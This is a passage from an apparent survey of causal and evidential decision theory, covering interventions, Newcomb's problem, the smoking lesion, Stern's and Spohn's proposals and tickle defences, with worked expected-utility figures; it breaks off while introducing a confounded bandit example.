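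Roughly, a set of variables causes X if your decisions cannot change X without changing something in the set, and no smaller set meets this condition. In Heckerman and Shachter's canonical-form diagrams, each variable that responds to a decision is a deterministic function of its parents, and the uncertainty lies in variables that do not respond. These diagrams closely resemble Pearl's structural equations with error terms. Adding a decision for each variable, either to leave the variable alone or to set it to a value, reproduces Pearl's interventions.

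Their definition makes causal claims relative to the decisions available. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is unresponsive to the choice between one box and two, so the diagram should have no arrow from the choice to the prediction, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. If the agent can also make a binding commitment before the predictor examines her, the prediction is responsive to that decision. The diagram then needs an arrow from the commitment to the prediction, and committing to one box has the higher expected utility. This fits the difference Yudkowsky found between Newcomb's problem and the gum problem.

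Dawid uses a similar diagram for statistical questions, with a regime indicator in place of the decision. In a comment on Dawid's work, Shpitser (2022) describes the approach as using graphs, interventions and decision nodes, without potential outcomes or other counterfactuals. For the smoking lesion, the causal assumptions would be that half of people carry the gene, that 50% of carriers and 10% of others get cancer, and that these figures are the same whether people follow their own habits or an intervention determines whether they smoke. The risk of cancer is then 30% whether the intervention makes people smoke or prevents them from smoking.

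Influence diagrams assign no probabilities to the decision, so they leave out whatever the decision reveals about its causes. The evidential figures of −32 and −18 require P(gene | smoke), which cannot be calculated without knowing how often carriers and non-carriers smoke. The diagram also does not help an observer forecast the agent's choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem makes such a forecast, but the diagram can represent only the forecast itself, with a fixed probability, and not how the predictor reached it.

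Leaving this out is harmless when the agent's choice is connected to the outcome only through its effects. In the disputed problems, leaving it out assumes an answer to the question at issue. MacDermott and colleagues therefore borrow the squares and diamonds but assign probabilities to the decisions, so one graph can express both rules.

### Deriving a graph from choices

So far, we have started with a graph and derived choices from it. Several theorems do the reverse. They extend earlier results showing that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with particular probabilities.

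Pablo Schenone's *Causality* (2018) states axioms that are equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph. The graph matches the independences in the decision maker's beliefs, and its arrows point from what she treats as causes to what she treats as effects. Roughly, she treats X as a cause of Y if changing X, with the other variables held fixed, changes how she would bet on Y. The paper also gives a preference-based argument for Pearl's method of computing interventions.

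In the smoking lesion problem, an agent is offered a ticket that pays $1 if a person gets cancer. She would pay up to 50 cents for it if someone had given the person the gene, and up to 10 cents if someone had removed it. Neither price would change if someone then made the person smoke or abstain. Her bets imply a causal graph with an arrow from the gene to cancer and none from smoking to cancer.

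*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) derives structural equations from preferences over interventions. If the preferences satisfy the paper's axioms, which resemble standard axioms for counterfactuals, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the external factors and a utility function that together account for every preference. The paper also characterises when the model is unique. An outsider could in principle use the result to test whether someone's choices fit any causal model.

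In both results, the person already has preferences about what happens when somebody sets a variable. The axioms therefore describe someone who distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it, but they do not show that she should regard her own choice in Newcomb's problem as setting a variable.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt start from an agent's competence instead of its preferences. Their agent is told about changes to its environment and keeps choosing well. They prove that, in almost all environments that satisfy their assumptions, anyone who knows the agent's best choice under every such change can work out the causal graph and probabilities for the variables that affect its utility.

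An agent's choices can reveal this information. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella exactly when it thinks rain is more than 30% likely, and an experimenter wants to know how likely it thinks rain is naturally. The experimenter announces that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent thinks the natural probability is p, its total probability of rain is q + (1 − q)p. An agent that starts taking the umbrella when q reaches 12.5% must therefore have p = 20%. The experimenter can then hold a barometer needle at "storm" and repeat the test. If the agent still switches at 12.5%, it does not treat the barometer as a cause of rain. If the experimenter seeds the clouds instead and the switching point falls, the agent treats the clouds as a cause.

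Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version for agents that make mistakes. If the agent's losses from imperfect choices are small, the recovered model is close to the true one, and its error goes to zero as the losses do. The results assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that matter to its utility, and that no single decision is best under every change. The second assumption is needed because if taking an umbrella were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the weather.

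*General agents contain world models* (Richens, David Abel and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the restriction on what the agent can affect. The agent acts repeatedly in an environment it can fully observe, and pursues goals that take several steps. If it succeeds often enough on a wide enough range of such goals, its choices reveal approximately how likely each of its actions is to lead from one state to another. The more steps there are in the goals it can achieve, the more accurate this information must be. An agent that only pursues immediate goals can do well without it.

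These theorems support Pearl's view that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with new situations. But their environments contain no predictor and no gene that influences both the choice and the outcome. The decision has no open back-door path, so P(y | a) equals P(y | do(a)), and an evidential agent would pass the same tests as a causal one.

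## Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention

An intervention has no causes in the graph, but real choices have causes such as beliefs, habits, genes and moods. Anyone who computes expected utility by graph surgery therefore has to explain why an agent is justified in ignoring the causes of her own choice.

### What a missing arrow claims

On Yudkowsky's reading, a variable drawn without parents can still have causes. Those causes are in its error term, and drawing the variable this way assumes only that its error term is independent of the others. A coin toss has causes such as the force of the thumb and the movement of the air, but researchers can draw it without parents in a medical trial because those causes have no connection with the patients' health.

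For Yudkowsky, this is why assigning treatment by coin flip makes a trial valid. Suppose a drug does nothing, half the patients have a mild illness from which 80% recover, and the other half have a severe illness from which 40% recover. If doctors give the drug to 75% of the mild cases and 25% of the severe ones, 70% of treated patients recover and 50% of the others do. If doctors instead flip a coin to decide who gets the drug, about 60% recover in each group. The coin flip makes treatment independent of severity even if nobody has measured severity, so a graph with no arrow into treatment satisfies the Markov condition.

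On this reading, an agent's choice counts as an intervention if its causes are unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. The choice need not be free in any special sense. If someone picks a lottery number because it is her daughter's birthday, her choice qualifies because the birthday has nothing to do with the draw. If a patient takes a drug because she feels ill, her choice qualifies only if her graph includes how ill she feels.

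By stipulation, the choice in the disputed problems shares a cause with the prediction or the cancer, so it does not meet the standard. Yudkowsky's reading therefore explains why graph surgery works for most choices but does not justify surgery on the act in Newcomb's problem. To fix this, he adds a variable for the output of the agent's computation.

An agent in front of the boxes could imitate the researchers and toss a coin to choose. If the predictor cannot foresee the result, her act is independent of the prediction. But she must still choose whether to follow the result, and the predictor may have foreseen that choice.

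### Hitchcock's defence

Christopher Hitchcock defended an interventionist version of causal decision theory in *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016). As part of this defence, Stern reports in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock recommends that anyone who discusses a decision problem should use a causal model to state what causes what and which question they are asking. Hitchcock calls this method causal decision metatheory, and an evidential theorist could accept it too. Wu's structural decision theory is another attempt to base causal decision theory on causal models.

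In the other part, an oracle tells a smoker that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that her lungs will blacken. She would enjoy smoking. Causal theorists disagree about this case. On Howard Sobel's version of the theory, she has a reason to abstain, because her chance of cancer would be higher if she smoked. On Lewis's version, she should smoke, because the oracle's news has settled the state of her lungs.

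Stern thinks that an agent who learns from an oracle that her lungs will blacken should obviously smoke, but that most causal theorists have trouble justifying that choice. They hold that objective causal influence matters, and smoking still causes cancer whatever the agent knows. Hitchcock's agent instead conditions on an intervention, so she can take the oracle's news into account in the ordinary way. Once she knows that her lungs will blacken, learning that she has intervened to smoke gives her no further evidence about cancer.

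She must first suppose the intervention and then condition on the blackened lungs. If she reversed the steps, she would learn only that her lungs will blacken if she doesn't intervene, so intervening to abstain might still seem to prevent the blackening.

### Schwarz's first two objections

Hitchcock's treatment assumes there is an intervention to condition on. Schwarz objects that there may be none. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines whether she takes one box or two, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it cannot examine that disposition perfectly. The choice then has no error term, so nothing in the model could count as an intervention on it, yet she still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots have freedom from prior causes, but robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

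Schwarz's second objection is that an available intervention may be the wrong kind of event to condition on. Suppose that random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they qualify as interventions in the technical sense. But she does not control them, and if she conditioned on one, she would be evaluating a muscle spasm rather than a choice.

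Both objections are serious for Meek and Glymour's proposal, in which the agent conditions on an intervention as an event that might occur. They are less serious for Pearl's formula, because replacing an equation is a calculation that one can carry out whether or not anything could set the variable from outside. But the result then describes a hypothetical situation, and a causal theorist must still explain why it should guide an agent whose choice has ordinary causes.

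### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Schwarz credits Stern with a third objection, which applies even if the agent is certain that she is intervening. It arises when she knows the causal graph but is unsure of the probabilities that go with it.

Stern illustrates the difficulty with two weather forecasters. The first gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a probability of 0.8 each, and the second gives each a probability of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. You know that one forecaster is right but have no idea which, so your probability for bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as credible as the second, and your probability for bad air rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. This is sensible reasoning, even though you are certain that neither event affects the other and that they share no cause.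 Your probabilities therefore violate the Markov condition, although each forecaster's probabilities satisfy it.

An agent's own intervention can be evidence about an outcome it does not affect. Schwarz imagines someone who divides her credence equally between two hypotheses. Under the first, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of getting cancer. Under the second, both chances are 10%. Smoking has no effect on cancer under either hypothesis. If she conditions on intervening to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her probability of cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she conditions on intervening to abstain, her probability of cancer falls to 0.18.

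With utilities of 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, her expected utility is 10 − 82 = −72 for smoking and −18 for abstaining. She would abstain because smoking is evidence for the worse hypothesis. Conditioning on interventions was supposed to prevent this kind of advice.

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, avoids the problem with a theory he published in 2017 as interventionist decision theory. The agent follows three steps:

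1. List the causal hypotheses K that she takes seriously. Each consists of a graph and a set of chances that satisfy the Markov condition for that graph.
2. Within each hypothesis, compute the expected utility of intervening to perform the act.
3. Average the results, weighting each hypothesis by her present credence in it.

Written out, this is

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_y P_K(y | do(a)) × U(y)

where Cr(K) is her credence in K and P_K is the probability that K assigns. The weights are the same for every act. In the example, smoking has an expected utility of −80 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and abstaining has −90 and −10. The averages are −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so she smokes. The calculation for Stalnaker's smoker in the previous section used the same method, since it held her credence r in the causal explanation fixed.

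Stern's formula has the same form as Lewis's but uses different hypotheses. Each of Lewis's hypotheses specifies in full how everything the agent cares about depends on her acts. James Joyce, himself a causal decision theorist, complained that no human being can think about such a hypothesis. In Stern's version, the agent needs to consider only the variables relevant to her decision and any common causes of them. Stern admits that even this can be too much to ask, because people often overlook common causes.

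Stern's agent can also make no decision and let her habits take over, an option that most theories leave out. In the previous section's example, half the population smokes and 30% get cancer. For someone typical of that population, leaving the matter to habit has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 30 = −25, halfway between deciding to smoke and deciding to abstain.

### Whether interventions are still needed

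Stern's averaging already removes one kind of misleading correlation, so Schwarz proposed using it to remove the others too. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could represent Lewis's two hypotheses, that the opaque box is certainly full and that it is certainly empty, as two sets of chances for the same graph. Taking both boxes would then have the higher expected utility even if she conditioned on the act itself, so she would not need interventions.

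Schwarz, in *IDT again*, withdrew this suggestion after talking to Stern. Causal modellers usually require a graph to be minimal, which means that removing any of its arrows would make it violate the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be full, its contents are independent of the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the box is unnecessary and the graph is not minimal. Giving the million a probability just below 1 would not help. If taking two boxes reveals the agent's disposition, and the predictor is 99% reliable, the probability of the million given two-boxing is still 1%.

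An agent who knows the predictor's success rate therefore has only one orthodox hypothesis, in which her act is correlated with the contents of the box. Conditioning on an intervention would remove the correlation, but Schwarz thinks she can hardly regard her decision as an independent error term, because she is confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. He concludes that even Stern's theory recommends acting on a spurious correlation here.

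In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern suggests that an interventionist two-boxer can reply that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the model causes it. On this view, the agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that she is not making a genuine choice, but she should still decide what to do on the assumption that she is.

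The reply preserves two-boxing, but it requires the agent to base her act on a possibility that she considers very unlikely. Lewis's argument for two boxes does not require this, because it applies even to someone whose choice is entirely predictable. A causal theorist who finds Lewis's argument convincing does not need to claim that the choice is an intervention. A definition of genuine choice is unlikely to persuade a causal theorist who doubts the argument.

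### Agents who are unsure whether they can intervene

Stern took a less demanding view of agency in his 2019 paper. He argued that agents should regard themselves as intervening in some situations, as not intervening in others, and should be uncertain in the rest. For example, a person with a strong habit may reasonably doubt that her deliberation affects what she does. Stern also argued that Meek and Glymour's advice ignores the different ways an agent can fail to intervene. He showed that the most natural extension of their formula to uncertain agents fails, and proposed generalising his own theory instead.

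The smoking example shows how conditioning can go wrong for an agent who is unsure whether she can intervene. If she can intervene, smoking has an expected utility of −20 and abstaining has −30. If she can't, smoking has −32 and abstaining has −18. Suppose her credence that she can intervene is 0.7, and that people who can't intervene smoke half the time. She thinks that if she can intervene, there is a 90% chance she will use this ability to smoke.

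If she conditions on smoking, her credence that she can intervene rises to 0.63 / 0.78, or about 0.81. If she conditions on abstaining, it falls to 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. The expected utilities are about −22.3 for smoking and −21.8 for abstaining, so she abstains. But abstaining has the higher expected utility partly because it is evidence that she lacks control over her smoking, and abstaining cannot change whether she has that control.

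Averaging in Stern's manner keeps her credence at 0.7 for both acts:

- smoke: 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−32) = −23.6
- abstain: 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−18) = −26.4

She now smokes. The previous section's threshold of 7/12 for this example came from conditioning. It agrees with averaging only because interventions in that calculation were equally likely to go either way.

This treatment is attractive for an agent who has only partly broken a habit. In Newcomb's problem, however, it does not change the previous section's threshold of about 99.9%, which won't satisfy either side.

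### Evidence about what comes after the act

The smoker whose lungs will blacken has evidence about something downstream of her act, which Stern calls exotic evidence. Hitchcock's method yields sensible advice in her case because the blackened lungs lie on the only path from smoking to cancer. Stern found that the method fails when the evidence concerns a collider, a common effect of the act and something else that matters.

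Interventionists can handle some colliders. Stern describes Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two genes make people short. One also makes people smoke, and the other also causes lung cancer. Muggsy is short and dislikes smoking. If he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, so his shortness probably comes from the cancer gene. An evidential theorist therefore sees some reason for him to smoke. An interventionist deletes the arrow from the smoking gene to smoking, which removes that reason. This works because Muggsy's height is not an effect of his smoking.

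Treating an agent's choice as an intervention does not work when the act itself helps to produce the evidence. Suppose that an act D and a state S are independent, and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent gets 10 if S = 1, and choosing D = 0 adds 1 in either state. A reliable oracle then tells her that D and S will match.

| | D = 1 | D = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the state is 1 | 10 | 11 |
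| Payoff if the state is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility, conditioning on the match | 10 | 1 |
| Expected utility, holding the state's probability at 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

Given the match, the state S must be 1 if D = 1 and 0 if D = 0. Conditioning therefore favours D = 1 by a wide margin, although D = 0 is better in either state and the act does not influence the state. Surgery on D does not remove the correlation, because it deletes the arrows into D, while the correlation comes from the arrows from D and S into the match.

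Stern uses an example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. Tonight a burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down its door. A crystal ball that is never wrong shows you that your door will be broken down by morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. If you do, the kick explains the broken door, and you have no special reason to expect a burglary.

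Suppose the kick has a utility of −1 and a burglary −100, and a storm also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the door. If you don't kick, the burglar and the storm are about equally likely explanations, so the probability of burglary is about 0.5 and your expected utility is about −50. If you kick, the probability is 0.001 and your expected utility is −1.1. An agent who conditions on the crystal ball's news will therefore kick. Causal theorists should object, because kicking a door has no effect on which house a burglar has chosen.

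### Stern's rule for exotic evidence

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention as well. The agent conditions on something outside the graph having brought the door down, independently of both her kick and the burglar, rather than just on the door being down. This deletes the arrows into the door, so the door no longer connects the kick to the burglary. The probability of burglary is then 0.001 for both options, and the expected utilities are −1.1 for kicking and −0.1 for leaving the door alone. In the oracle example, the same rule keeps the state's probability at 0.5 and gives expected utilities of 5 and 6.

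Stern needs a justification, because the agent has learned only that the door will be down, and Bayesians normally tell people to condition on exactly what they have learned. He concludes that a genuine choice must be autonomous in two ways. Other factors in the model must not cause it, and it must be independent of anything the agent already takes as settled. He traces the second requirement to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to any past event. Stern argues that treating the act as an intervention secures both kinds of autonomy unless the agent has exotic evidence, in which case one has to secure the second separately.

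The rule works well when the evidence has an independent source. Suppose a smoker's lungs are already black, and she uses a published statistical model that includes only the future state of people's lungs. She knows hers will be black because they already are. That cause precedes her present choice, so treating the future state of her lungs as the result of an intervention describes her situation correctly.

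Stern's rule discards too much in the burglary case. Suppose you can also buy insurance for 5 that covers the whole loss. Under the rule, the probability of burglary is 0.001, so insurance saves only 0.1 on average and you should decline it. But you know that your door will be down, and if you don't kick it, there is about a 50% chance that a burglar will be responsible, which makes the insurance a bargain. Followers of Lewis who expect not to kick the door can use the 50% figure for every option, so they leave the door alone and buy the insurance. Stern's agent ignores both the burglar and the kick as explanations for the broken door, although only the kick would be her own doing.

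Stern takes no position on whether refusing to kick is rational. He notes that if causal theorists can reach their verdicts only by giving up ordinary conditioning, this may be the start of a new argument against them.

### Restrictions on the chances of a choice

*The Chances of Choices* offers a different solution to both problems Stern had found, one about uncertain chances and the other about exotic evidence. Stern asks what must be true for an agent who simply maximises conditional expected utility, as Meek and Glymour proposed, to follow causal advice. He answers by restricting how likely each option can be just before the agent decides.

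The weaker restriction, Chance Transparency, requires the agent to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Those chances are then the same under every hypothesis she considers, so her choice is not evidence for one hypothesis over another. In Schwarz's example, suppose her chance of intervening to smoke is 50% under both hypotheses. Conditioning on smoking then leaves both her credence in each hypothesis and the probability of cancer at 0.5. The expected utilities are −40 and −50, the same as under Stern's averaging formula.

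Transparency does not solve the problem of exotic evidence, because an agent can be certain of all the chances and still learn about a collider. Stern therefore considers a stronger restriction, Chance Indifference, on which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. His example is a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if smoking is the cause than if a genetic condition is, so conditioning on the news gives her a reason to smoke. But the news also raises her chance of smoking above 50%, which violates Chance Indifference. Stern concludes that nobody can make a genuine choice while already having evidence that results from that choice, and that the woman should deliberate as if her baby will be underweight for reasons unrelated to her choice.

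Stern gives a similar reply to J. Dmitri Gallow, who applied the rule for exotic evidence to agents who are certain that their evidence will result from their own choice. Stern says that such agents are not making genuine choices, so the standards of practical rationality do not apply to them.

The oracle example with D and S shows that Chance Indifference does not always exclude exotic evidence. The probability that D = 1 is 0.5 before the oracle speaks and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 given a match, so D on its own is independent of whether there is a match. The choice therefore passes Stern's tests for autonomy, yet conditioning still recommends the dominated act. Stern could exclude the case by assuming faithfulness, under which an act must be correlated with its effects. But the independence here comes from an ordinary fair chance, and it is hard to see why a change from 0.5 to 0.6 in the probability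 that the state is 1 should affect whether the choice is genuine.

Chance Indifference is also implausible as an account of choice. An honest official who turns down a bribe was very unlikely to accept it, and people normally give her credit for the decision. Stern acknowledges that the restriction may be naive. If it is false, he says, that could begin an argument against causal recommendations.

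### Spohn's reflexive models

Wolfgang Spohn thinks an agent should include the cause of her choice in the graph. He had been a committed two-boxer in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. You will have no reason to drink at noon, and since you know this in advance, it seems you cannot sincerely form the intention.

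Spohn distinguishes the act of drinking from the decision to drink, by which he means the whole state of beliefs and desires that produces the act. If you decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. You should decide to drink, since the money is worth far more to you than avoiding the illness. At noon you carry out the decision, because for Spohn being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

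A reflexive model is a graph that contains both the agent's decision and her act. Spohn's model of Newcomb's problem replaces the agent's disposition with her decision in the disposition graph from the previous section, so deciding on one box has the higher expected payoff. Every arrow is an ordinary causal arrow, so Spohn claims to remain within causal decision theory. He still advises the person with the smoking gene to smoke, because the gene, not her decision, causes the cancer.

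Ellery Eells had already put the agent's decision into the graph and reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, some earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. An agent who knows what she has decided learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction.

### From the reflexive graph back to the act

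Spohn also wants to show that one-boxing is the right act in an ordinary graph, which has no variable for the decision. When one removes a common cause from a graph, its two effects remain correlated, so one must draw an arrow between them. His general rule is to draw it from the earlier effect to the later one, which in Newcomb's problem would be from the prediction to the act. Surgery on the act would delete that arrow, and the agent would take both boxes.

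For effects of the agent's present decision, Spohn therefore changes the rule and always draws the arrow away from the act, even if it points backwards in time. Surgery then leaves the arrow from the act to the prediction in place, and the theory recommends one-boxing. Spohn stresses that this arrow does not represent backward causation and only records that the act and the prediction share a cause. He defends the change by arguing that the timing of the decision's other effects should not matter. Under the general rule, surgery would disconnect the act from effects of the decision that precede the act but not from those that follow it.

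A causal theorist can agree that timing should not matter but draw the opposite conclusion, by deleting both connections. Ordinary surgery on the full reflexive graph has this result, because setting the act and leaving the decision alone does not change the prediction, whether the prediction comes before or after the act. One-boxing follows only if the agent sets the decision, so Spohn's argument depends on changing which variable the agent controls.

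Spohn's own variant of the smoking problem raises a related difficulty. In it, the desire to smoke causes cancer directly, and smoking itself is harmless. Spohn says that a rational person should not have the desire and so should not smoke. That is good advice for someone who can still avoid the desire, but someone who already has it gains nothing by refusing a cigarette, because the desire causes cancer whether or not they smoke.

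Timing causes the same trouble in Newcomb's problem. In the usual story, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so a decision she makes then cannot have influenced the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along without having thought about it, and that deliberation only reveals the commitment. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone has raised the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of the toxin puzzle, where the agent receives the offer before the scan. An agent who finds no such commitment in herself has no decision left that could influence the prediction, so on Spohn's own principles she should take both boxes.

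## Decisions that use evidence about the agent

By deliberating, Spohn's agent learns what she was already committed to. People often learn something similar before they act, when they notice a craving, a hunch or a leaning towards one option. Whatever produced the feeling may also affect the outcome. A graph that includes the feeling as a variable shows how noticing the feeling should change the agent's forecast of the outcome.

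### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that an evidential decision theorist can smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The gene presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices this desire, or "tickle", already has the evidence about her genes that smoking would have given her. As Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains, the tickle lies on the path between the gene and smoking:

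smoking ← craving ← gene → cancer

Conditioning on the craving blocks this back-door path.

In the earlier example, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoked. Suppose those rates arise because 96% of carriers and 24% of non-carriers have the craving, five in six people with the craving smoke whether or not they carry the gene, and nobody without the craving smokes. An agent who notices the craving raises her probability for the gene from 0.5 to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. Her probability of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, whether or not she smokes.

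| Expected utility under EDT | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Before she notices the craving | −32 | −18 |
| After she notices the craving | −32 | −42 |

Smoking now beats abstaining by 10, the same margin as under CDT. The figure for smoking has not changed because every smoker has the craving, so smoking already implied it. The figure for abstaining has fallen because most abstainers lack the craving, and she now knows that she has it.

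The calculation works only if some people with the craving abstain. Otherwise, "craving and abstaining" would have probability zero, and the probability of cancer given that combination would be undefined. The same problem already arises for people without the craving in the example, since none of them smoke. CDT still gives them an answer, because graph surgery does not depend on how often people in their position smoke. Their probability of carrying the gene is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, so their probability of cancer is 0.12. If they would enjoy smoking as much as anyone else, smoking has an expected utility of −2, compared with −12 for abstaining.

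The gene must also influence smoking only through the craving. Suppose it weakens willpower too, so that 90% of carriers with the craving smoke but only 60% of non-carriers with the craving do. If an agent has the craving and assigns a probability of 0.8 to having the gene, smoking raises that probability to 0.72 / 0.84, or about 0.86, and abstaining lowers it to 0.5. The expected utilities are about −34.3 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, so she abstains even though she knows she has the craving.

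### Noticing one's own deliberation

Eells later developed an iterated version, the metatickle defence. In it, the agent calculates expected utilities, notices which act the result inclines her towards, treats that inclination as new evidence and calculates again.

The agent with weak willpower in her genes can try this. Her first calculation inclines her to abstain. Suppose this inclination is as strong evidence about the gene as abstaining would be, so her probability for the gene falls to 0.5. Her probability of cancer is then 0.3 under both options, and smoking has the higher expected utility, −20 against −30. She begins to lean towards smoking, which is evidence that she has the gene. If that leaning is as informative as smoking itself, her probability of cancer rises to about 0.44, again under both options, and smoking still has the higher expected utility, about −34.3 against −44.3.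 Her deliberation therefore ends with her smoking.

This works because each inclination contains all the evidence that the corresponding act would provide. Real people don't know their own minds this well. If the gene can still influence the step from the last inclination an agent notices to the act itself, the act remains evidence about the gene. Perfect self-knowledge causes a different problem, because an agent who becomes certain that she will smoke gives abstaining a probability of zero and so cannot compare the two options by ordinary conditioning. The defence therefore requires an agent who knows her motives exactly but remains unsure whether she will act on them.

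Jeffrey's ratifiability criterion, which Vassend treats as another example of the same strategy, relies on this gap between decision and act. An agent should choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that she has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable about what she decides, and that she could still slip when carrying out her decision. If she has decided on one box, taking one is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If she has decided on both, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Only the decision to take both boxes meets the criterion. Evidential theorists who favor one-boxing therefore have a reason to reject the criterion, but they would also be rejecting the most systematic way of getting the smoking case "right".

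### Leaving a system alone

Vassend uses the term sophisticated EDT for a theory that holds fixed whatever confounds the relation between act and outcome. He argues that even this theory can't model some ordinary reasoning, and his example has no predictor and no gene. Your computer mostly works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairs and there is no shop nearby, so you should leave it alone. Two claims support this conclusion:

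1. Leaving the computer alone does not change the probability that it will work.
2. Tampering with it lowers that probability.

A simple mechanism makes both claims true. A hidden component is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, a switch copies it 90% of the time, and the machine works exactly when the switch matches the component. The numbers are invented, but the structure is Vassend's. If you leave the machine alone, it works with probability 0.9. If you force the switch into either position, you break its link with the component, and the machine works with probability 0.5. CDT treats leaving the machine alone as an act that changes neither the graph nor its probabilities, so both claims hold.

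In EDT, the natural translation of the first claim is P(works | leave alone) = P(works). The second becomes P(works | tamper) < P(works) for each way of tampering. But P(works) is an average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is, so if one of them equals the average, the others cannot all be below it. For example, if the machine works with probability 0.9 when left alone and 0.5 when tampered with, and you are 10% likely to tamper, then P(works) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and leaving the machine alone raises the probability to 0.9.

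Vassend requires only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's acts would fit the agent's other beliefs, not that the agent actually makes one. A student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing if she studies and the same chance if she doesn't can't reasonably give herself a 90% chance overall, even if she has no opinion about whether she will study. Conditioning on further variables does not remove this conflict, because it is not due to a common cause.

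However, the proof works only for an agent who might tamper with the machine, because it multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of tampering, which must be above zero. An agent who is certain to leave the machine alone can accept both claims, with P(works) at 0.9 and P(works given tampering) at 0.5. The second probability can be defined even though tampering has probability zero, because Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic.

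Such an agent can reject the first claim and still get the right advice, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5. Vassend thinks this has a drawback. If your computer malfunctions about once every three weeks, you would naturally think it has a 2/3 probability of getting through next week. Under EDT, that can't be your overall probability, which also depends on how likely you are to interfere. A defender of EDT can answer that the record comes from weeks when nobody interfered, so 2/3 should be your value for P(works | leave alone), and you don't need an overall probability to choose.

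The evidential theorist needs a reason to use 0.5 for tampering. Undisturbed machines with the switch in position 1 have a 90% chance of working, so from the record alone she would expect forcing it there to be harmless. Vassend allows that she could add a variable for the act and give it the right conditional probabilities. But if she may copy those probabilities from causal calculations whenever she likes, he says, she could also set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)), and evidential and causal decision theory would no longer differ.

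This does not follow. She can use her knowledge of the mechanism because her tampering would come from outside it and be unrelated to the hidden component. In the smoking lesion problem, she believes that people like her smoke more often if they carry the gene, so she cannot use the causal figure unless she has other evidence, such as a craving. Vassend's argument is stronger against evidential theorists who want to do without causal notions altogether, since they have no obvious way to arrive at 0.5 before anyone has tampered with the mechanism.

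### Inclinations as causal information

CDT recommends smoking regardless of the craving, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not the agent carries the gene. But when the better option depends on a hidden factor, a causal decision theorist can use an inclination as evidence of which option to choose.

Suppose a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book names one of the cities, based on a 99% reliable prediction of where he will go, and he will die if he goes to the city it names. If he thinks the book more likely names Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. But once he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, his probability that the book names Aleppo should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. CDT then recommends Damascus.

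Andy Egan presented cases in which causal decision theorists make choices they know they will regret. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce replies that Egan's agents choose too early. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires them to process all the available information about the effects of their acts before making a binding choice. For the man choosing between cities, this includes what he can learn about the book from his own leanings. His calculation settles only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, and CDT is then indifferent between them. He will probably die anyway, but he will have no grounds to regret overlooking something he knew.

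### The casino

A case with a better ending comes from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payouts, named after slot machines. In this one, a casino has noticed that two things determine which of two machines a gambler plays: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other. The gamblers don't know that these factors matter. The casino programs the machines to detect both factors and vary the chance of winning:

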